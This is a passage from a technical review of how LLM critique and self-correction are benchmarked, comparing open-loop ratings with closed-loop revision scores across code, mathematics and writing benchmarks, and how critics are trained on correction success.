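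The model fixed 68 of the roughly 84 ARC answers that had been marked wrong. Many of those answers were probably already right but in a form that the checker missed, since a model that had misunderstood the questions would be unlikely to correct 81% of them on a second look. The critique instructions prescribe how to state the final answer, so they probably fixed the format. If so, the benchmark counted formatting fixes as successful critiques.

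How much this matters for the main result depends on which datasets one leaves out:

| Average change after self-critique | o1-mini | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| All eight datasets | +3.3 | −5.1 to −1.8 |
| Without ARC and College Math | −2.9 | −6.7 to −2.1 |
| Also without GPQA and MMLU-STEM | +8.5 | −2.6 to +0.6 |

Removing only the two datasets where o1-mini's initial score was suspiciously low turns its gain into a loss. But this comparison is biased against o1-mini if format also explains its large losses on GPQA and MMLU-STEM. The last row leaves out all four doubtful datasets. On the remaining four, which are all mathematics with open answers, o1-mini improved its answers substantially, and the other models changed theirs very little.

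So the claim that o1-mini was better at correcting itself still seems to hold, but the claim that self-critique harms ordinary models looks weaker. Even the 8.5 points may be too high, because o1-mini's starting score on Minerva Math was also rather low.

### Later scores on the same tasks

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), by many of the same researchers, reports scores for a new critic, SCRIT, on RealCritic's tasks. SCRIT is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fine-tuned on its own critiques.

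| Critic | Wrong answers only | Half right, half wrong | Qwen2.5-72B's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 39.7 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
| SCRIT | 50.0 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| o1-mini | 51.6 | 65.7 | 65.8 |

The improvement on wrong answers is convincing because SCRIT beat the original model on all eight datasets, by 5 to 23 points. On the mixed set, almost two-thirds of the 4.4-point gain came from MMLU-STEM, where the score rose from 42.1 to 64.7. The average gain on the other seven datasets was 1.8 points. SCRIT's training critiques were all about mathematics, so it would be surprising if it had learned that much about criticising science. Part of the MMLU-STEM gain may come from learning to state its final answers properly. A separate version trained on 10,000 critiques of science problems scored slightly higher on the mixed set, at 63.9.

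If each critic's fix rate was the same on the first two sets, the original model changed about 24% of right answers to wrong ones, SCRIT 26% and o1-mini 20%. These estimates are rough, like those in the previous section, but they suggest that training increased how often SCRIT fixed wrong answers without reducing how often it spoiled right ones. SCRIT fixed wrong answers nearly as often as o1-mini, so o1-mini's lead on the mixed set probably comes mainly from spoiling fewer right answers.

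The table omits the accuracy of the initial answers, which is needed to interpret the last column. In the original RealCritic tests, Qwen2.5-72B scored 64.0% from scratch. SCRIT's corrections raised the score from 61.7% to 62.9%, but if the model's initial answers were about as good this time, that is still below its score before any critique, and only o1-mini's corrections improved on the initial answers.

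All of these critics are built on 2024 models, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The tasks may also have become too easy to tell strong critics apart. o1-mini already scored 93.8% on GSM8K in cross-critique. A model that can solve nearly every problem by itself will score close to 100% regardless of the quality of its critiques, at least when it also makes the corrections.

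Newer reasoning models raise a further difficulty because they criticise and revise their work many times before answering, so there is no separate initial answer from which to count fixes and breaks. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) try to measure this kind of criticism with an "effective reflection ratio", which is the share of words and phrases signalling self-checking that occur in responses that end in the right answer.

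One of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved 55.6% of a set of hard competition problems and had a ratio of 0.26. The ratio would have been about 0.56 if right and wrong responses had contained equally many self-checks, so wrong responses must have contained about three and a half times as many on average as right ones. The checks may have been useless, or the model may have checked itself more often on harder problems.

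After training on its own critiques, the same model solved 60.2% of the problems, and its ratio rose to 0.38. Because more of the responses were now right, the ratio would have risen to about 0.30 even with the same balance of self-checks as before. The rest of the rise suggests that a smaller share of the model's self-checks went to failed attempts, though the ratio can't show whether any particular check led it to correct a mistake.

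## Benchmarks on code

The checker may have caused some of the doubtful results in the previous section by marking right answers wrong because of how the models wrote them. Code benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because a computer can run the revised program and check whether it does what it should, however it is written. An incorrect program is also unlikely to pass by luck, since a test suite usually tries many inputs.

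As described earlier, though, tests can pass a faulty program or reject a good one, for instance by accepting only one particular fix. Some tests are wrong. Chae, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *COFFEE-GYM*, chose not to use two existing debugging benchmarks partly because some of the reference solutions failed.

### Whether the reviser uses the critique

Even with good tests, the score depends on how the reviser responds to the critique. Chae and colleagues measured this with programs submitted to a competitive programming site, where users often make several wrong attempts before a right one. To produce a correct critique, GPT-3.5-Turbo compared a wrong program with the same user's eventual solution and described the change needed. For a wrong critique, it described the change from one wrong attempt to the next. GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote test inputs, and running the correct program on them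 gave the expected outputs, for about 35 tests per problem. In a sample of 200 wrong programs, none passed every test, though one passed 98.5% of them.

They score a critique by the share of tests that the revised program passes. This gives partial credit, so a critique of that last program would score 0.985 even if the reviser changed nothing. To compare revisers, they counted only programs that passed every test:

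| Reviser | With right critiques | With wrong critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 53.0% | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43.4% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 36.0% | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, trained to follow critiques | 52.0% | 28.4% |

GPT-4-Turbo fixed about half the programs whichever critique it received, so a benchmark that used it as the reviser would barely distinguish good critics from bad ones. The trained reviser separates the critiques much better. It was trained to write the correct program after a right critique and the user's next wrong attempt after a wrong one.

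This reviser may not judge other critics' work equally well. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the right and wrong critiques from different instructions, so the reviser may have learned to tell them apart by their writing style. Some of the "wrong" critiques may also have been partly right, since a user's next attempt can fix one bug and leave another.

The reported correlation between the trained reviser's results and the critiques' labels is only 0.149, barely above the 0.135 for GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of the critiques' text. If there were equal numbers of right and wrong critiques, the pass rates in the table imply a correlation of about 0.24. The same calculation reproduces the reported correlations for the other three revisers, so the 0.149 may be a mistake or may have been calculated differently. Both 0.149 and 0.24 are low, as expected when each critique gets only one revision.

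### When a vague request beats a critique

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, varied both the reviser and the feedback. They gave five models the same 572 faulty Python programs, one at a time, with six kinds of feedback. Most of the programs were exercises with bugs that a program or a model had introduced, but 178 contained real bugs from open-source projects. These are the averages over the five revisers:

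| What the reviser received | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| A critique from a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8% |
| Warnings from a tool that inspects code without running it | 49.2% |
| The message "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| The results of the tests | 57.9% |
| A critique from a model that had seen the solution | 62.9% |
| All of the above except the first | 63.6% |

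All the programs were wrong to begin with, so these figures are fix rates. The first critic's critiques accompanied repairs to 48.8% of the programs, but a fixed message with no information about the bug did better with all five revisers. After three rounds of feedback and repair, the fixed message was still ahead for every reviser on each of the three sets of problems.

One case shows how a critique can do harm. A program called a function with too many arguments. When the reviser was given the test results, which showed the mismatch, it corrected the call. The critique from the model that had not seen the solution discussed several other matters, including how the program imported its cryptographic key. In response to that critique, the reviser added exception handling and left the faulty call in place.

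The critic was GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the revisers, and it had no test results to work from, so these results don't show that a vague request is generally better than a critique. On the real bugs, its critiques did about as well as the fixed message (43.4% against 43.5%), although the message led by about five points in the first round of the repeated-repair experiment.

The six kinds of feedback ranked in nearly the same order with each reviser, though the top two sometimes swapped places, as did the bottom two. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues described earlier, changing the reviser reversed the order of three critics, but those critics scored within about two points of each other. Rankings seem to carry over between revisers when the feedback differs a lot in quality.

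The two best kinds of feedback both leak information about the answer. A critic that has seen the correct program can pass parts of it to the reviser, so the 62.9% is not a fair estimate of what a very good critic could achieve without seeing it. Test results include the expected outputs of the same tests that are then used to check the revision.

Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of the experiment with an earlier version of the benchmark. The fixed message again beat the uninformed critiques, 57.5% to 50.2% with GPT-4o and 62.5% to 56.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reused the original programs and feedback, so the result confirms how revisers respond to these critiques but is not evidence about other critics. They also built a small Java set. On its 50 programs with logical errors, the fixed message scored highest, though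 not significantly higher than test results. They suspect that the Java test reports were less informative.

### c-CRAB

Short exercises with inserted bugs are a narrow test of a critic. People who review code for a real project also comment on its design, its documentation and whether it follows the project's conventions. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, a benchmark built from such comments. Each task is a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code that others review before accepting it.

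They began with 1,313 human review comments on 671 pull requests to Python projects and narrowed them down as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2, removed comments that did not raise a specific, checkable issue, such as thanks and requests for clarification. This left 595 comments.
2. The researchers set up an environment for each pull request in which its code could run.
3. GPT-5.2 turned each comment into a test. The test had to fail on the code that the human had reviewed and pass on the later version that dealt with the comment. After up to three attempts per comment, 481 had a working test.
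4. A coding agent (Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6) received the code and the human comment, but not the test, and tried to fix the issue. If its revision didn't pass within a fixed number of attempts, the researchers dropped the comment. This left 234 comments, each with a test, on 184 pull requests.

To score a review tool, the benchmark has it comment on each pull request without seeing the human review. A coding agent then revises the code using the tool's comments, and tests check which of the human reviewer's issues the revision has resolved. This is the cleanest comparison of critics among the benchmarks discussed so far, because the coding agent and the code under review are the same for every tool.

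The fourth step matters most for interpreting the scores because it keeps only issues that this agent has already fixed using the human comment. If the agent then fails to fix an issue using a tool's review, it is fairer to blame the review.

The fourth step doesn't entirely rule out the agent as the cause of a failure. In that step, the agent was allowed several attempts and worked from the human comment that raised the issue. In the scoring, it works from all of a tool's comments on the pull request, which average more than seven for two of the tools. Some failures could therefore come from chance or from comments about other issues. The fourth step also removed more than half of the comments that had a working test, so the benchmark is weighted towards issues that are easy to explain to this agent and easy for it to fix.

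### What the review tools scored

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests passed (of 42) | Structural tests passed (of 192) | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 16 | 59 | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 13 | 45 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 16 | 38 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 16 | 31 | 20.1% |
| Human reviewers | 1.3 | 42 | 192 | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that current systems solve "about 40%" of the tasks. This figure combines the results of all four tools, at least one of which led to a passing revision for 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%). The best single tool achieved 32.1%.

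The human score is 100% because the fourth step in building the benchmark discarded every human comment that did not lead to a passing revision. Before that step, 234 of the 481 human comments (49%) led the agent to a passing revision. The gap between 32% and 100% therefore exaggerates the difference between tools and people. However, 49% is not the right figure to compare the tools with either, because they might also have scored lower on the discarded issues.

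Behavioural tests run the code and check what it does. Structural tests inspect the source text or the program's interface for an expected change. Three of the tools passed the same number of behavioural tests, and Devin Review passed three fewer. The whole difference between first and last place therefore comes from the structural tests.

Claude Code may also have had an advantage as the reviewer, because it was the reviser too and might be better at acting on comments like its own. Zhang and colleagues don't report the control discussed earlier, which is how many tests the agent would pass if they simply asked it to improve each pull request, without a review. In FeedbackEval, such a request was enough to repair half of the programs. It would surely achieve less here, where the agent would have to guess what a particular reviewer wanted, but the tools' scores should still be compared with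 the control's score rather than with zero.

### Two reviews and their fixes

Zhang and colleagues give two examples of why they prefer tests to other ways of comparing a tool's review with a human one.

The first comes from a library for building Telegram bots. A keyboard in this library is a list of rows of buttons, and the pull request added a check for lists nested too deeply. The human reviewer noticed that the new line looked inside the first row before checking that it was a row. The function would therefore crash on the malformed keyboard `[1]` instead of returning False. Codex made the same point and also listed two other malformed keyboards that could cause problems.

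The two comments scored 0.00 on BLEU, which measures text similarity by counting shared runs of up to four words. They scored 54.59 out of 100 on a measure based on numerical representations of meaning. The test made from the human comment passes the keyboard `[1]` to the function and expects False. With Codex's review, the agent produced a revision that passed. The test doesn't depend on how a comment is worded, and any sensible repair would have passed it.

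The second example is harder to judge. A pull request to PostHog, an analytics product, added a field for storing a list of column names, with a limit of 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit, because three 60-character names might not fit. Claude Code also objected to the limit, warning that long names might be cut off or fail to save. It suggested either matching a similar field in the project, which allowed 400 characters, or documenting the limit. The agent followed the first suggestion, but the revision failed because the test checks for `TextField` in the source code. A judge model compared the two comments and classified them as raising the same concern.

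Zhang and colleagues count this as a success for the test because the human's fix removes the underlying problem, while the longer limit only postpones it. Their criticism of the review is fair, since a name of 401 characters would still cause trouble and `TextField` is no harder to write.

But the test also seems flawed, because it checks whether the code contains the human's remedy. A revision that removed the limit in some other way would fail too. A behavioural test would try to save a long name. A 400-character limit would then pass or fail depending on the length of that name, and so on what length the project needs, which neither reviewer states. The tool's suggestion also had a precedent in the same project.

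The human's reason is also weaker than the tool's. In the line under review, the limit applies to each name separately, so three names of 60 characters would fit easily, as would their combined length of 180. The human proposed the better fix, although the tool correctly described when the limit would cause a problem.

The review arguably found the fault and proposed a mediocre fix, so a score of zero seems too harsh. The zero is easier to defend if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a tool can replace the project's own reviewer.

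This matters beyond one example because 82% of the tests are structural. Some have to be, because a test of behaviour might not detect the requested change. In another project, for example, a reviewer asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` in place of `IS_COLAB` to match the existing code. Other structural tests may accept only one fix where several would work. Two of the researchers checked 50 tests against the comments they were based on and agreed with each other 84% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the tests were faithful to the comments. They mention some tests that covered only part of a comment and others that were too closely fitted to one implementation.

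### What a pass rate leaves out

c-CRAB gives a tool no credit for a valid issue that the human reviewer did not raise. To see how much this might matter, Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 77 (84%) useful. The sample is small, and they counted any valid issue or suggested improvement as useful. Still, the four tools made 3,528 comments and there were only 234 tests, so most of the useful comments must have received no credit.

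The tools also commented more often than people did on missing tests and unusual inputs, and less often on design, documentation and ease of maintenance. A low pass rate can therefore mean that a tool's reviews are poor or that they cover different issues from those one human reviewer raised.

A false alarm in a review lowers the score only if it leads the agent to spoil a fix that it would otherwise have made. All 234 tests fail on the initial code, so the pass rate measures how often the agent fixes problems, but not whether it damages working code while following the reviews. A tool could therefore raise its score by commenting on everything that might be wrong. Claude Code's reviews led to 75 passes from 1,336 comments, and Codex's to 47 from 324, so Claude Code had the higher pass rate, but Codex had more than twice as many passes per comment.

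*CR-BENCH* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measures this drawback directly. It takes bugs that developers fixed in large Python projects and traces each one to the pull request that introduced it. A review tool comments on that pull request, and a judge model sorts the comments into those that identify the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise, which covers comments that are false, irrelevant or trivial. The scoring is open-loop because nobody revises the code in response.

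They tested two models, each with a single review of the pull request and with a second pass in which the model was told to look for bugs it had missed and improve its comments. The comment counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Model and method | Known bugs found (of 174) | Comments | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 47 | about 1,320 | about 220 |
| GPT-5.2, told to look again | 57 | about 1,120 | about 380 |
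| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 32 | about 910 | about 230 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to look again | 48 | about 1,500 | about 790 |

When GPT-5.2 looked again, it found ten more bugs but also made about 160 more comments that were noise, or 16 for each extra bug. GPT-5-mini made about 35 for each extra bug. A score based only on the bugs found would favour looking again for both models. GPT-5.2's gain of ten bugs out of 174 could be chance, but its increase in noise is too large to be explained by chance.

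On a second review, GPT-5.2's ratio of useful comments to noise fell from 5.11 to 1.95, but its precision rose from 3.56% to 5.10%. Ordinary precision doesn't reflect this drop either, because here it counts every comment that misses the known bug as a mistake, even a valid one. The ratio depends on how well the judge model recognises noise, and c-CRAB's tests were meant to avoid relying on a judge model in this way.

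Pereira and colleagues report that engineers find that noisy review tools reduce their productivity, and are less willing to adopt them. A coding agent can work through seven comments on every pull request without getting tired, so a benchmark that uses one as the reviser misses a burden that people would notice. A benchmark like c-CRAB could measure part of this burden by reporting passes per comment alongside the pass rate, and by running each project's existing tests before and after the revision to count what the agent broke.

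## Where open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree

In c-CRAB, a judge model matched one review of a database field to the human reviewer's concern, but the revision made with that review failed the test. A single case can't show which kind of score to trust. To find out, researchers have to score the same critiques, or at least the same critics, both ways.

### A larger critic with the same reviser

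Kim and colleagues computed both scores in the WritingBench experiment described earlier, which changed one model at a time. For the open-loop score, a judge model (gpt-oss-120B) read the task, the initial answer and the critique, but no revision. It rated how specific, actionable and constructive the critique was, and whether it described the answer faithfully, covered the main weaknesses and put the important ones first. The closed-loop score was the change in the answer's score after revision, as measured by the benchmark's own evaluator. The judge model also rated how closely the reviser had followed the critique.

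Five models revised their own answers, using critiques from a smaller critic and then from a larger one. The Qwen3 revisers received critiques from Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the Llama revisers from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. These are the average changes when the larger critic replaced the smaller one, on ten-point scales:

| Reviser | Rating of the critique | How closely the reviser followed it | Improvement from revision |
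|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

Switching to a larger reviser instead added 0.31 to 0.56 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that a higher-rated critique does not reliably lead to a better revision.

The two scores disagree only about how much better the larger critic was, since it scored higher on both the rating and the improvement with all five revisers. The two scales also measure different things, so there is no reason to expect a critique rated one point higher to raise the story's score by one more point.

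An improvement of 0.09 is larger than it looks. On WritingBench's usual 100-point scale it is 0.94 points, about as much as the same reviser gained in the control experiment from a second attempt without a critique. Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these comparisons, but repeated runs elsewhere in their paper suggest that only the smallest of the five improvements could easily be noise.

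The two smaller Qwen revisers followed the larger critic less closely, yet their answers improved more. Partly following an ambitious critique can evidently help more than fully following a modest one. Measuring how closely a reviser follows a critique may help explain a result, but it can't replace checking the revision.

### Critiques that ask for too much

To show how a better-rated critique can go unheeded, Kim and colleagues describe four tasks on which Qwen3-8B revised the same answer with each critic's critique:

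| Task | Rating of the critique, smaller and larger critic | How closely the reviser followed it, smaller and larger critic |
|---|---|---|
| Martial-arts story | 8.33 and 9.00 | 8.75 and 3.50 |
| Report on quantum computing | 8.67 and 8.83 | 8.00 and 2.50 |
| Comparison of two earphones | 8.50 and 8.67 | 7.00 and 2.00 |
| Love poem | 7.83 and 8.67 | 8.25 and 3.00 |

In the martial-arts story described earlier, the larger critic proposed a redesign. The reviser added a few symbols and one subtler exchange, but never connected the rival to the climax and left the dialogue preachy. The proposed changes depend on each other, so making only two or three of them achieves little.

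The earphone comparison failed for a different reason. The larger critic asked for figures on quick charging and details of the speaker drivers, but the reviser had no source for either. A more capable reviser might be able to redesign the story, but without a way to look up the earphone figures, it would still have to omit them or risk inventing them. For the poem, the larger critic asked for 12 to 14 lines, but the reviser wrote 17, which also exceeded the task's limit of 16.

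Kim and colleagues chose these four cases because they showed the mismatch, and they are far from typical. The score for following the critique fell by at least five points in each, while the average fall for this reviser was 0.22 points. About one such case in every 24 tasks would produce that average if nothing changed on the other tasks.

The ratings are also less decisive than they look. Each appears to be the average of six whole-number scores, one for each quality the judge considered. If so, the larger critic's lead on the quantum computing report and the earphone comparison would come from a single extra point on one of the six, which the same judge might not give on a second reading. Kim and colleagues don't report how good the eight revised texts were, so although the cases show a reviser failing to carry out ambitious critiques, the revisions made with those critiques may still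 have been better.

### Whether rankings survive a change of reviser

A closed-loop score depends on the critic, the reviser and the task. Critics could still rank in the same order with every reviser, as they did on WritingBench, though the critics in each pair there differed greatly in size.

Lan and colleagues provide another test in CriticEval, where two revisers worked from three sets of critiques that GPT-4 had rated out of ten:

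| Tasks and source of the critiques | Rating of the critiques | InternLM2-20B revises | Llama-2-70B revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code: Llama-2-70B | 2.24 | 7.2% right | 5.3% right |
| Mathematics and code: InternLM2-20B | 7.53 | 10.3% right | 12.5% right |
| Mathematics and code: human experts | 8 | 50.5% right | 42.3% right |
| Text tasks: Llama-2-70B | 5.63 | 5.71 out of ten | 5.54 out of ten |
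| Text tasks: InternLM2-20B | 6.85 | 5.80 out of ten | 6.32 out of ten |
| Text tasks: human experts | 8 | 7.48 out of ten | 7.11 out of ten |

The ratings and the corrections put the three sources in the same order every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts' critiques score 8 by definition and almost had to come first, so the main uncertainty was the order of the two models.

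Differences in critique ratings are not proportional to differences in revision accuracy. On mathematics and code, InternLM2's critiques rate more than five points above Llama-2's but lead to right answers only 3 to 7 percentage points more often. The experts' critiques rate just half a point above InternLM2's but raise accuracy by another 30 to 40 percentage points. Answer leakage probably explains some of that increase.

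The 7.53 may also be a mistake. InternLM2's critiques average 6.03 over all nine tasks and 6.85 on the five text tasks, so they should average about 5.0 on the other four. The same calculation for Llama-2 gives 2.23, almost exactly the reported figure. A rating of 5.0 would leave the order unchanged and make the jump to the experts' critiques less strange.

On the text tasks, the gap between the two critics depended on which model revised. InternLM2's critiques beat Llama-2's by 0.78 points when Llama-2 revised, but by only 0.09 when InternLM2 revised. Someone who had tested only with InternLM2 as the reviser might have concluded that the two critics were equally good.

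The kind of error also affects whether the two scores agree. The subtle errors in CriticEval are hard to find but usually easier to fix than the complex ones, which can be hard to fix even when they are easy to find. An open-loop score therefore depends more on how hard the errors are to find, and a closed-loop score on how hard they are to fix.

Overall, large differences between critics seem to survive a change of reviser, while small ones may not, which fits the code experiments described earlier.

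Rankings may be less stable when a critic has learned to work with one particular reviser. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic, each with a different reviser, and used their critiques to create training data for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose by 3.63 points when the critic had been trained with Qwen3-8B itself, by 2.75 when it had been trained with Qwen3-4B, and by 2.29 when it had been trained with Llama-3.2-3B.

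This suggests that each critic would do best with its own reviser, so the ranking would change with the reviser. But the three revisers also differ in ability, and a critic may learn more from a stronger one. Repeating the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B as the target would help distinguish these explanations.

### Scoring newer critics both ways

Li and colleagues report both kinds of score for EnGRICH, their method of training models to write a critique comparing two answers and choose the better one. For the open-loop scores, GPT-5.5 compared the models' critiques with human-written critiques of the same answers.

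One measure uses only pairs of answers on which every model under comparison made the right choice, so that differences in the verdict can't affect it. GPT-5.5 splits a critique into separate claims and matches them to a checklist of three to seven points from the human critique. Each match earns between 0 and 1. If the matches add up to M, the critique makes a claims and the checklist has h points, the score is

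F1 = 2M/(a + h).

The other measure is the share of a model's correct choices that come with an unreliable critique. A critique is unreliable if its core arguments have an F1 score of 0.5 or less against the human's.

By that standard, the critiques were unreliable for 28.1% of the trained Qwen3-4B's correct choices and 17.1% of the trained Gemma3-12B's. When Li and colleagues trained versions without the part of the reward that assesses the critique, those shares rose to 34.2% and 25.8%, but the models' accuracy in choosing the better answer on the same dataset fell by only about one point. Verdict matching would therefore have given the two versions of each model almost the same score.

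"Unreliable" is a strong word for what this measures, because a critique also fails if it gives a good reason that the person didn't mention. Even the fully trained models scored only 18 and 19 out of 100 on the checklist measure, probably because of the variety of possible reasons as well as bad critiques.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the critiques helped an editor, which is their name for the reviser:

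1. The editor, either Qwen3-32B or Ministral3-14B, writes eight answers to each of 1,164 questions in mathematics, code and general use.
2. The critic compares answers in pairs until it has chosen two, then writes a critique of them.
3. The editor reads both answers and the critique and produces one final answer.
4. The researchers score that answer and subtract the score of an answer that the editor wrote directly.

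EnGRICH's critiques led to larger gains with both editors than those from critics trained by three other methods. EnGRICH also had the best open-loop scores, so it ranks first under both kinds of evaluation.

However, the critic chooses the answers as well as criticising them. The gain therefore has two parts:

final − direct = (chosen − direct) + (final − chosen)

In an invented example, 70% of direct answers are right, 76% of the critic's preferred answers are right, and 77% are right after editing. Choosing between answers accounts for six of the seven points gained, and the critique for one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their figure covers the whole procedure. EnGRICH was also better than the other three methods at choosing between answers on all seven preference benchmarks, so better choices could explain much of its lead. Giving the editor the same two answers along with each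 critic's critique would remove this advantage.

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, also report that the two kinds of evaluation agree. In their system, trained annotators criticise a model's draft caption for a video, and the model rewrites it. Cen and colleagues find that training on more accurate, complete and constructive critiques produces better models. But the annotators edit each critique until the new caption is accurate, so the final critiques have already passed a kind of closed-loop test.

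A simple feature such as length is a less dependable guide. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) examines critiques of generated web pages. With one critic, the average score of the revised pages rose from 38.5 for the shortest critiques to 54.0 for the longest. Critics trained with other objectives showed a weaker or irregular pattern. The researchers did not control length, so even the first critic's pattern doesn't show that longer critiques cause better revisions.

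### Four causes of disagreement

The disagreements have at least four causes, each of which calls for a different additional measurement.

#### A right verdict with a wrong diagnosis

The verdict score is too high for this group, which included about a third of the critiques with correct verdicts in RealCritic's audit. Rating the critique's text can correct the score if the judge can find the real error. A closed-loop score usually corrects it too.

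The most useful extra measurement is the verdict-only control described earlier. It needs many critiques, since one failed revision could be bad luck.

#### A right diagnosis that the reviser cannot use

Which score is wrong depends on what the score is used for. If a product will always use this reviser, the low closed-loop score is correct and the high open-loop rating is misleading. If the aim is to learn how well the critic finds faults, the closed-loop score is too low.

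Giving the same critique to a stronger reviser can reveal the problem, but the stronger reviser would probably write a better answer anyway. The fair comparison subtracts what each reviser achieves without a critique:

(strong with critique − strong without) − (weak with critique − weak without)

Kim and colleagues gave larger and smaller revisers the same critiques but ran the no-critique control only with Qwen3-8B, so their results don't show whether the larger revisers got more from the critiques.

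Rating how closely the reviser followed the critique helps separate this case from a bad suggestion. In the c-CRAB example, the agent did what the review proposed, so a stronger agent that did the same would have failed too.

#### A poor critique with a capable reviser

A reviser that succeeds despite bad advice makes the closed-loop score too high and critics harder to tell apart. Suppose the reviser gets a share s of the answers right whatever the critique says, and succeeds on a share u of the rest because of the critique. The score is then

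s + (1 − s)u.

If one critic has u = 0.8 and another has u = 0.2, they score 80% and 20% with a reviser that depends entirely on the critique (s = 0). With s = 0.9, they score 98% and 92%, and a benchmark would need about 29 times as many problems to tell them apart with the same confidence. Critics become harder to tell apart as revisers improve, unless the tasks get harder too.

The no-critique and shuffled-critique controls reveal the problem across many answers. For a single critique, Kim and colleagues have a judge assess whether the revision improved the weakness the critique described. This detects cases where the reviser fixed something else, but not cases where it would have fixed that weakness without the critique.

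Li and colleagues try to prevent the problem by forbidding the editor to solve the question from scratch or change anything the critique doesn't mention. If the editor follows these rules, the score should depend more on the critique. But it may also be less informative about ordinary revisers, which don't have these restrictions.

#### A sound critique of an answer that needed no change

A critic should approve a correct answer, but a closed-loop score gives that approval no more credit than a false alarm that the reviser ignored. If the score is the gain from revision, approval earns zero, the same as failing to fix a wrong answer. A verdict score credits the approval but not the false alarm.

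Ratings of a critique's text may also be wrong. On Kim and colleagues' rating form, critiques score high for pointing to concrete weaknesses and suggesting what to change, so one that correctly said "leave this as it is" would probably score low. Kim and colleagues also told their critics to give feedback that would help improve every answer, which leaves little room for approval.

The trained model in *CriticGen* left 20.11% of answers no better and no worse. This figure is inconclusive because it could include both answers that were already good and faulty answers that the model failed to improve.

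The remedy is to score right and wrong initial answers separately, and to report both the break rate and the share of right answers that the critic approves. If the critic approves nearly all of them and the break rate is still high, the reviser is changing right answers to wrong ones even when the critic approves them. If the critic raises many false alarms but the break rate is low, the reviser is ignoring them, and the same critic could break many more right answers when paired with a reviser that followed its critiques.

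## Training critics on correction success

Training is a harder test of the closed-loop score than any benchmark, because the critic changes to earn a higher score, including in unintended ways. A flaw in a benchmark score makes comparisons between critics less accurate but doesn't change the critics. For example, if a critique can earn full marks by giving away the answer, a benchmark overrates critics that happen to do this, while training teaches a critic to do it more often.

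### The training loop

Most recent systems use some version of this procedure:

1. Take a problem and one initial answer.
2. Have the critic write several critiques of that answer.
3. Have the reviser write one or more revisions with each critique.
4. Have the checker score the revisions.
5. Adjust the critic so that critiques whose revisions scored above the group's average become more likely, and the rest less likely.

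Because the critiques in a group all concern the same answer, an easy problem doesn't make a critique look good. A common way to do the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives each critique an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where r_i is the score of the revision made with critique i. Suppose the critic writes four critiques and only the first leads to a right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The first critique gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four revisions succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that problem. As Xie and colleagues point out, this concentrates training on problems where the critique could make a difference.

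This scoring method also rewards luck. If the critic wrote the same critique four times and each revision had a 50% chance of success, 87.5% of groups would contain both successes and failures, and training would encourage some copies and discourage others. Such errors cancel out over many problems, but they slow learning. Xie and colleagues first tried an older method (PPO) that trains a second network to predict how well each critique will do, but the network's predictions were too noisy and training was unstable.

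### Rewarding only the revision

CTRL, the method that Xie and colleagues settled on, trains a critic of computer programs in two stages while the reviser stays fixed. In the first stage, the critic receives hints based on test results. If a program passes, the hint is an instruction to be brief and positive. If it fails completely, the hint is a suggestion to start again, and if it fails in part, the hint includes the error message and the failing test. The researchers then fine-tune the critic on the resulting critiques with the hints removed, so that it learns to write such critiques without seeing test results. The second stage is the loop above, with a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

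These results are for the competition problems discussed earlier, where 7.88% of the initial programs were correct. The middle columns are shares of all programs, and the last column is an F1 score averaged over passing and failing programs.

| Critic | Right after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.2 |
| After the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.6 |
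| After both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.1 |

The first stage made the verdicts much more accurate but didn't change the pass rate, because the revisions fixed more wrong solutions but also broke more correct ones. The second stage raised the pass rate but barely changed the verdict score. The finished critic's pass rate was 11.76%, the same as the untrained model's when it could see the test results, so training on correction success made up for losing access to the tests. This is probably the clearest evidence that the critic learns something from the reward that verdict accuracy doesn't measure.

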